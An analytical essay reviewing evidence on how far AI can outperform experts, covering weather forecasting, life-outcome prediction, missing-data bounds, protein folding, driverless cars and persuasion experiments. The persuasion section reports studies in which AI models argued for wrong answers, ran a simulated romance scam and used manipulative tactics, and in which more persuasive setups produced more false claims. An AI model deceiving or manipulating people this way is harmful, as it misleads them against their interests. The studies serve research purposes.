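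If errors always doubled at this rate, each halving of the starting errors would add another five days to useful forecasts. But in 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that the gains shrink, because errors the size of a cloud grow much faster than errors the size of a storm system, and then spread to larger scales. The total gain is limited, however good the measurements become. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that starting conditions ten times as accurate as today's would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

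Forecasts of the weather on a particular day are limited because information about the atmosphere's starting state fades within roughly two to three weeks, according to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). Some slower patterns remain predictable for longer. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only these slow patterns. It roughly matched the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

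### AI models and physical models

Physical models calculate how air, heat and moisture will move, while AI models learn from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that ECMWF's own AI models typically make 5–15% smaller errors than its physical model in forecasts several days ahead. For rain and snow, the improvement provides between half a day and a day of extra warning.

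ECMWF still starts its latest AI system, in use since May 2026, from the physical system's estimate of current conditions. The AI models' advantage therefore doesn't come from more information about today's weather, and the physical model was leaving some of the available information unused.

A simple statistical correction can recover part of that information. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had an error score 25% lower than that of ECMWF's physical model. Correcting the physical model's systematic errors lowered its score by 14%, which left WeatherNext 2's score only about 13% lower than that of the corrected forecasts.

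The models also disagree with human experts about where hurricanes will go, and are usually more accurate. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to early September 2026, Google DeepMind's errors in predicting a storm's position five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters refine the output of computer models. The two were about equally accurate on wind strength. The Center's forecasters accept some loss of accuracy to avoid sudden forecast changes that might confuse people planning an evacuation, so part of the 30% may reflect that choice rather than a lack of skill.

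Unprecedented weather could be harder for AI because the training data contain no examples of it. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that ECMWF's physical model did better than AI models on such events. Wessel and colleagues object that this research mostly tested AI models that give a single forecast, which is an average of the possibilities. If a day is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C, such a model forecasts 35°C, and will seem to have missed a record of 40°C even if it had learned the probabilities correctly.

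They therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The corrected physical forecasts missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2, but their probabilities were less accurate. The comparison covers only heat and a single year.

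AI models now forecast the weather well using 40 years of records, though scientists once had good reasons to think that nobody could forecast it from past data alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an estimate that this would take about 10^30 years of records. That estimate applied only to one method, in which forecasters look for a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next. A close match for the whole atmosphere almost never occurs, but a neural network doesn't need one, because it learns general patterns that apply to new situations.

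### Tuning a forecast in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim question the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to forecast past weather from 732 starting times in 2020. For each starting time, they measured how far the forecast strayed from the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and repeated the process many times.

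The adjusted starting conditions reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases, continuing the adjustment over 32 days produced forecasts that stayed useful for 27.5 days and retained some skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's current state. If they corrected real errors in those estimates, large weather patterns must be predictable about a month ahead.

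But the changes may instead have made up for faults in GraphCast, which could improve its forecasts even if the original starting conditions were accurate. When Vonich and Hakim started another AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the same adjusted conditions, its error fell by at most 21%, in forecasts four days ahead. GraphCast's error at four days fell by 62%.

Vonich and Hakim's own later work strengthens this doubt. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting conditions. Since either change can remove most of the error, we can't tell from the improvement whether the error came from the measurements or the model. They now say their 30-day result is uncertain because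 of overfitting, in which the adjustments match the quirks of one stretch of weather.

AI weather models may also be the wrong tool for finding the limit of predictability. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the models lack the very fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described, because their training data leave out small, rapid movements of air. This omission helps the models forecast large patterns, since they learn the average effect of the small movements without the errors those movements bring. But errors may therefore grow more slowly in the models than in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched real weather, which should have been impossible after two weeks if cloud-sized errors ruin every forecast. Their reply depends on how well they have ruled out overfitting.

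The method requires knowing the future weather, so it cannot produce a real forecast. The two-week limit still holds in practice, but no one knows how much further ahead a perfect forecaster could predict.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Predicting people's lives has proved much harder than predicting next week's weather. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) describe the best-known test in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. They used data from a study that had followed American families since the birth of a child around 2000. By the time the children were nine, researchers had collected 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families.

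Salganik and colleagues asked teams to predict six outcomes for families when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

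Predictions were scored by R², which was 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the average had been predicted every time. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the best teams.

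The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. When many different methods make the same mistakes, the most likely reason is that the data lack information that all the methods need.

However, the teams had data on only about 2,100 families, and six times as many variables. If none of the 12,942 variables were related to a child's grades, about 650 would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Even an excellent method would struggle to distinguish weak but real patterns from so many false ones. The data may therefore contain real patterns that the teams could not find, and asking a million families the same questions might have led to better predictions.

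Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed, in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They concluded that the surveys missed important parts of people's lives and that methods can't learn every pattern from a limited number of cases.

National registers ease the shortage of cases. Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, used Danish records covering about six million people, with dated entries on health, jobs, income and addresses. Their model, life2vec, predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It did about 11% better than other methods on its main measure of accuracy, so with this much data a complex method could modestly outperform simpler ones. But early death is a different outcome from eviction or poor grades,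 so the study doesn't show whether those have become easier to predict.

### What missing data hide

Some limits come from missing information rather than chance. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss questions that researchers can't answer however many cases they collect, because the same kind of information is always missing.

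Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and later learns what happened to 80% of them, of whom 60% recovered. If *m* is the share of the missing patients who recovered, the overall recovery rate is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × *m* = 0.48 + 0.2*m*.

Suppose 48% of patients are recorded as recovered and the outcomes of another 20% are missing. The overall recovery rate is 48% if none of the missing patients recovered and 68% if all of them did. Their outcomes are already settled, so the uncertainty doesn't come from chance, but no one can narrow the range using these records alone. The width of the range always equals the share of patients who are missing, so records of a million patients would leave the same 20-point range if a fifth of them were missing.

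An analyst can narrow the range only by assuming something about the missing patients or by finding out more about them:

| Assumption about the missing patients | Overall recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48–68% |
| Their recovery rate is within 10 points of the others' | 58–62% |
| They recovered as often as the others | 60% |

Assumptions that narrow the range more are harder to believe. Patients may stop coming because they feel well, or because they are too ill to travel. If the hospital instead traces half of the missing patients and finds that 40% of those traced recovered, the range shrinks to 52–62% without any assumption.

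In election polls, nearly all the data are missing. Dominitz and Manski cite a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters get useful results only because they assume that people who don't respond resemble those who do, at least within groups of similar age, education and so on.

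The same problem arises when comparing two treatments, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under the other one. Suppose half of the patients choose treatment A and 70% of them recover, while half choose B and 50% recover. If everyone had taken A, between 35% and 85% would have recovered; if everyone had taken B, between 25% and 75% would have. A could therefore be anywhere from 60 percentage points better than B to 40 points worse. Randomly assigning treatments removes most of this uncertainty because it makes the two groups alike on average.

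Dominitz and Manski think that much of the skill here lies in choosing believable assumptions, and they see no sign that today's machine learning does this better than people. Most of the methods they reviewed fill in missing values by assuming that the missing cases resemble similar cases in the data. The two economists allow that a future AI might find an approach that nobody can yet imagine. An AI might also search doctors' notes for the reasons patients stopped coming, but it would then be using more data. With only the original records, an AI that reported a recovery rate of exactly 60% would be less trustworthy than a statistician who reported a range of 48–68%.

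### What a photograph of the eye reveals

Data sometimes contain information that experts haven't noticed. Doctors had studied photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for decades without knowing that the images could reveal a patient's sex. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported this discovery in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (2018). They trained a neural network on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients.

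Given photographs from a man and a woman chosen at random, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. It also estimated patients' ages to within 3.3 years on average. Eye specialists had little reason to look for signs of either, because they could ask the patient. Their failure to see a patient's sex in the photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well they find signs of disease, which they train for years to recognise.

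The same photographs revealed much less about future heart attacks and similar events. When only one of two patients would have such an event within five years, the network gave that patient the higher risk 70% of the time. A standard risk score, based on facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, did so 72% of the time. The same data can therefore leave much room for AI to outperform experts on one question and little on another.

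### Protein shapes

Scientists knew that a protein's amino acid sequence held most of the information needed to predict its shape long before they could reliably make that prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen and colleagues unfolded a protein and found that it could fold back into its working shape by itself. The sequence of amino acids in such proteins must therefore largely determine their shape.

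In the 2020 round of a regular contest, teams used protein sequences to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* that Google DeepMind's system had a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of a protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms. The other teams were strong competition because they were specialists with their own software.

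AlphaFold compared a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so pairs that vary together are probably close. AlphaFold had also learned from many thousands of protein shapes measured in laboratories. Its success therefore depended on decades of new data as well as on a better method.

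### When poor predictions show that the answer is missing

Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about long-term political forecasting, quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, rests partly on the finding that experts did no better at it than newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein may be right about politics, but the experts' failure is weak evidence for it, because experts can miss information that the data contains. In 2017, for example, eye specialists could not tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, although it can be detected there.

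Failed predictions are stronger evidence of a limit in the data when many different methods have failed after learning from a large number of cases. The Fragile Families Challenge tested many methods, but on relatively few cases. Bounds like those on the recovery rate are conclusive because they follow from arithmetic and don't depend on anyone's skill.

Even a proven limit on accuracy applies only to a particular set of data, and new measurements can raise it. Weather forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather stations because so much of it is ocean, used to be much less accurate than those for the north. *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) shows that the gap almost closed around the end of the 1990s, once forecasters learned to use satellite measurements well. Satellites had been observing the weather for decades by then,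 so forecasters had lacked both enough data for the south and good methods for using the satellite data they had.

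## Are skilled persuaders close to the limit of persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction concerns persuasion, which is harder to score than forecasting. Researchers can check a forecast against what happened, but they don't know how far a good argument should move a listener. Most therefore measure changes of opinion. They ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, let them talk to a persuader and ask again. They then compare the change in ratings with that of a control group that didn't have the conversation.

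The limit of persuasion depends on the audience. Someone whose agreement starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can move up by only 10 points, and a committed opponent may not move at all. Listeners can also resist persuasion by growing suspicious, arguing back or leaving.

### The first leads over human persuaders

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short debates against either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, education and politics. The odds of a participant moving towards the opponent's view were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a person without it. This means that GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% (1.81/2.81) of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

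Without the personal information, GPT-4 had no clear lead over people. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The human debaters had no financial reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,242 people in which human persuaders were paid for success. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each of ten questions and earned money for correct ones, while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for either the right answer or the wrong one.

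With Claude as the persuader, quiz takers chose the answer being argued for in 67.5% of cases, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When humans argued for the right answer, they succeeded 85% of the time, so the largest possible lead over them was 15 points, and Claude led by 3.5 points. When they argued for the wrong answer, they succeeded 35% of the time, and Claude led by 10.3 points. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the same human persuaders, though it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

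### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) investigated why some models persuade better than others. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. No human persuaders took part. The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points, and the table shows how much various changes added.

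| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, leading developers' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |

The most effective training for persuasion used a second model, trained to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, this second model picked the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. With this method, a small open model became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

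The gains from model size showed no sign of a plateau when plotted against the logarithm of computing power, since a straight line fitted the results as well as a curve did. But each further 1.6 points requires ten times as much computing power, so the gains do flatten when plotted against computing power itself. Moving from the leading models' 10.6 points to about 15 would take a thousandfold increase. Among leading developers' models, size made no reliable difference, perhaps because each company trains its models differently. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

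Training for persuasion also helped the leading models much less than the open ones, which had started at 7.3 points compared with the leading models' 9.8. That might mean the leading models were closer to a limit. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a leading model's candidate replies are more alike, so the second model has less to choose from. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found no significant difference between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, but it had only three to five results for each group.

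The changes that made models more persuasive mostly also made them make more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But accuracy fell: when the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive set-ups moved opinions by 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

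The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with much stronger human opponents. The skilled persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

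| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinions about 55% further than the debaters did, although its lead looks small on a 100-point scale. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

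Coaching helped the debaters only a little. Forty-three of them came back and spent eight hours using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, which could be chance. The gap between them and the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

Hackenburg and colleagues also detected no differences in persuasiveness among the 56 debaters, although about 18 conversations each is a small sample. The highest estimate for any individual debater was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. If no AI had taken part, such similar results from accomplished debaters would have looked like good evidence that they were close to the limit of persuasion.

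### The advantage of writing faster

The debaters had reached a limit on how much a person can type. They wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before each reply, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, 12 instead of 37.

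So a well-prepared debater may persuade about as well as AI when both use the same number of words. This could also explain why GPT-4 had no clear lead without personal information in the school-uniform debates, where Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. But the debaters had weeks to prepare for ten issues, while an AI can argue about almost anything without notice.

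In these conversations, speed gave AI most or all of its lead, so persuasion by text resembles chess more than Narayanan's classification suggests.

However, his preferred comparison group, a team with simple tools, might do better. One such tool would be a searchable library of prepared paragraphs. The human persuaders in the experiment couldn't use one, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. The persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A team of debaters who could paste in their best material might close much of the gap.

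Making even more claims would probably bring AI smaller gains. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with 4.2 extra points. If each further tripling added the same amount, the next 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. At the AI's usual density, those claims would fill nearly 6,000 words, which take about 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The typical conversation lasted only 14 minutes, even though participants were paid to stay.

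### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

People can agree with an argument without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). Talking to an AI about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

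The set-ups that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of models and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Facts about the issue worked well on opinions but produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine several tactics, such as appealing to emotion and helping people plan when to act, produced an increase of 23.7 points.

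Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. Sympathisers sign more readily than opponents, so a large effect on behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that AI has changed many minds.

The petition experiments had no human persuaders, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers in a donation experiment. Its 2,888 participants could each give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, but they presumably don't usually canvass by typing.

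This is AI's largest lead over professional persuaders, but it doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest, because the participants could lose only £1.

### Acting against one's own interest

The quiz experiment comes closer to testing the prediction because wrong answers cost the quiz takers money. They got 70% of the questions right on their own, 62% when a person argued for the wrong answer, and 55% when Claude did. Claude lowered their accuracy about twice as much as the human persuaders did, but those persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained persuaders.

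However, the quiz takers believed they were choosing the answer that would earn them money. It is unclear whether the prediction requires people to know that they are acting against their own interest. If it doesn't, most fraud qualifies, since victims usually expect to gain something, but if it does, the quiz is not evidence for or against the prediction.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated romance scam, in which the persuader builds an emotional connection before making a request. AI and human operators followed the same instructions. People complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human operators'. According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), the conversations lasted about a week. This is the best evidence against the prediction, but complying with a request in an experiment is very different from sending a stranger one's savings.

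Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that ethics prevents researchers from running a more realistic test. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using questions about public policy, finance and health. Some of the decisions involved real money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between countries and topics. Using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make it more successful. The study had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether a trained person would have done better.

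*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the evidence is already proving their prediction wrong. It cites the GPT-4 debates and several suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. Participants in the debates weren't asked to give anything up. The deaths are a serious reason to think that chatbots can do harm, but human manipulators have also led people to ruin and death. Without a comparison, such cases can't establish that AI is better at manipulation than trained people are.

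### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A follow-up survey in September 2026 covered 2,782 participants from the experiments with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, so AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

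The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later. When the participants received another £1 and decided again how much to give, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on their decision.

### A modest lead or an early one

These results fit the view that AI has a modest advantage over skilled people. It moves opinions a few points further, mostly by writing more, and little of that lead remains after a year. Some theories of communication also hold that psychology strictly limits how far anyone can be persuaded. Outside a paid experiment, many people wouldn't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

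But the experiments gave AI little chance to use its other advantages. The political conversations lasted at most ten turns, while an AI could talk to the same person every day for a year, and to millions of others at the same time. The personal information that added only 0.4 points was limited to basic facts about people and their stated views, far less than an assistant might learn from years of private messages. The AI Futures Project asks whether someone who had seen only their native village could have predicted a persuader like Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs.

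The human persuaders were also limited, because they were all strangers to their audience and worked only in writing. Friends, doctors and others the listener already trusts might do much better, as might experienced negotiators who can meet the other person face to face.

The evidence on patience is mixed. In the quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point with each question. Nearly all of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that after quiz takers saw through one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice less often. This didn't happen with human persuaders. In the romance scam, by contrast, people came to trust the AI more than the human operator. Quiz takers sometimes knew the right answer, but someone in an online romance has few ways to check what the other person says. A patient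 AI may therefore gain most from deception when its claims are hard to check.

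## When a small advantage over experts has large effects

AI leads skilled persuaders by only a few points on a 100-point scale. Whether this lead matters depends largely on how many times someone can use it and how serious each mistake is. Two people can therefore agree about how close experts are to the best possible performance and still disagree about what would happen if AI reached it.

### Long tasks

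Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task 37% of the time (0.99^100), while one who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it 90% of the time.

| Number of steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

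Two workers may score almost the same on a test of single steps even though one can do jobs that the other almost never finishes.

This assumes that nobody catches the mistakes. If the first worker has a colleague who finds and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the pair get 99.9% of steps right and the gap disappears. Small differences in reliability therefore matter most when mistakes stay hidden until the end.

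Wasted time multiplies too. Second Thoughts gives the example of a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, each taking twice as long, so the whole project takes four times as long. Much smaller differences can have a similar effect on a large project. If seven levels of planning each add 10% unnecessary work, the project takes 1.1^7, or about 1.95, times as long.

The same essay uses a puzzle to show how much the choice of plan matters. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour each, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. You can find how far the fly travels by adding up an endless series of ever shorter trips, but it is quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Both methods would get full marks in an exam graded only on the answer.

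### A betting edge of four points

Suppose a bettor can make even-money bets on events that have a 54% chance of happening, while everyone else thinks the chance is 50%. At even money, the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run is 2p − 1 of the total, where p is the true chance. Here that is 8%. Each win multiplies the bettor's capital by 1.08 and each loss multiplies it by 0.92, so the typical growth per bet is

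0.54 × ln(1.08) + 0.46 × ln(0.92) ≈ 0.0032, or 0.32%.

Over 1,000 independent bets, this compounds to about 25 times the original capital, though roughly one such bettor in ten would still lose money through bad luck.

The advantage would be very hard to detect in a forecasting contest. Someone who says 54% has an expected Brier score of 0.2484, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50%. Even a 50% chance of telling the two apart at the usual level of statistical significance would require about 2,400 questions.

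In practice the bettor would earn much less. The first three rows of the table assume that the bettor chooses the best stake for the conditions.

| Conditions | Typical capital after 1,000 bets, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| No costs, and the market stays at 50% | 25 |
| A fee of 2% of each stake | 6 |
| The market moves to 52% before the bettor can bet | 2.2 |
| The true chance is 52%, but the bettor believes it is 54% and stakes 8% | 1.0 |

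The growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, so halving the edge from four points to two cuts the growth rate to a quarter. The bettor also has to know how large the edge is. In the last row, a bettor who overestimates it by two points stakes too much and typically gains nothing, despite being right about which way to bet.

Markets also have a limited size. Suppose nobody will accept a bet of more than £1,000. A bettor who starts with £10,000 soon reaches that limit, and from then on each bet earns £80 on average. After 1,000 bets the bettor has around £87,000, compared with typically £246,000 if stakes were unlimited. A bettor who starts with £1 million makes about £80,000 over the same number of bets, a gain of only 8%.

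Competitors shrink the advantage further. If rivals buy the same AI, they will bet on the same events until the market price reaches 54%, after which the forecast is worth nothing to any of them. The bets also may not be independent. A single polling error could make a thousand bets on the districts in one election all lose.

### Driverless cars

In driving, the best possible crash rate is zero, so the percentage reduction in crashes shows how much of the possible improvement a machine has achieved. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places.

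A passenger would hardly notice the difference in safety between Waymo and average human drivers. Someone who travelled 10,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once every 27 years with human drivers and once every 150 years with Waymo. But Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, with about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance.

Waymo made this comparison itself. It took the human crash rate from police records for the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

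An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. Driverless car companies had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which reports met that standard.

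Both studies compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk, drowsy and distracted ones, so neither shows how Waymo compares with an expert. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers or for taxi drivers. If careful professionals crashed half as often as the average driver, Waymo's crash rate would be about 64% lower than theirs.

Other people's driving limits how much further Waymo can reduce its crashes. Of its roughly 180 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the insurance institute's figures, found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

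*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviewed Waymo's descriptions of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The article classed only four of the 78 as having mixed or unclear fault. Preventing those four would have reduced Waymo's total by 5%.

Waymo could probably prevent some of the others too, because a car's behaviour affects how often people hit it. In one crash the article describes, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane just past an entrance ramp, and two other vehicles collided as one tried to get round it. But even a perfect driver stopped at a red light can't avoid every car that comes up too fast from behind. The lowest crash rate a driverless car can reach will therefore stay above zero while people drive the other cars, though it should fall as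 fewer people drive.

### Noah Smith's three mechanisms

Noah Smith accepts in Noahpinion that machines may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He argues that they could still transform the economy because they combine a roughly human kind of intelligence with the memory and speed of computers and can exist in large numbers.

The first mechanism is copying. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, but a company can add artificial minds by building another data centre. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. For physical work, artificial minds also need robots. A data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant, whereas a person's brain has to travel with the body.

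Smith's second mechanism is pooling know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody can fully explain how Zeiss makes them, because each employee knows different tricks and may not be aware of using them. Chinese companies that refine rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, have built up similar know-how over four decades.

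Smith imagines a rival refinery that records everything its workers do with smart glasses, gloves and sensors. An AI could compare the recordings and suggest small changes. Many would fail, but the gains from the successful ones would compound. If 100 changes each raised output by 0.5%, total output would rise by about 65% (1.005^100 ≈ 1.65), although none of them required a brilliant idea.

This is plausible, but Smith offers no example of a factory that has done it. The refinery would record its own workers, who don't know the Chinese companies' tricks, so the AI would have to rediscover them by trial and error. Each trial takes as long as the chemical process does, which limits how fast the AI can learn, much as it does in a laboratory.

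The third mechanism relies on what Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities that he thinks a machine could learn even though people can't grasp or explain them. Engineers might use AI to control turbulent air, or the hot gas in fusion reactors, without anyone understanding how the AI does it. The AI weather models that now beat physical models are a real but modest example.

Cloud laws fit Smith's conclusion less well than copying does. If an AI could control turbulence that no team of engineers could predict, it would be far ahead of the experts at that task, whether or not we call it cleverer. But cloud laws give AI an advantage only where experts fall far short of the best possible performance, while copying would matter even if every copy were no better than a competent employee.

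### Speed, cost and number of copies

AI can do some work far faster than experts without doing it better. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and in 2024 a group of mathematicians began translating a proof into Lean so that a computer could check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete version in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem had already been proved, and mathematicians had spent about two decades developing methods for the translation, so the result mainly shows Claude's speed.

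Prices are falling quickly too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five tests fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

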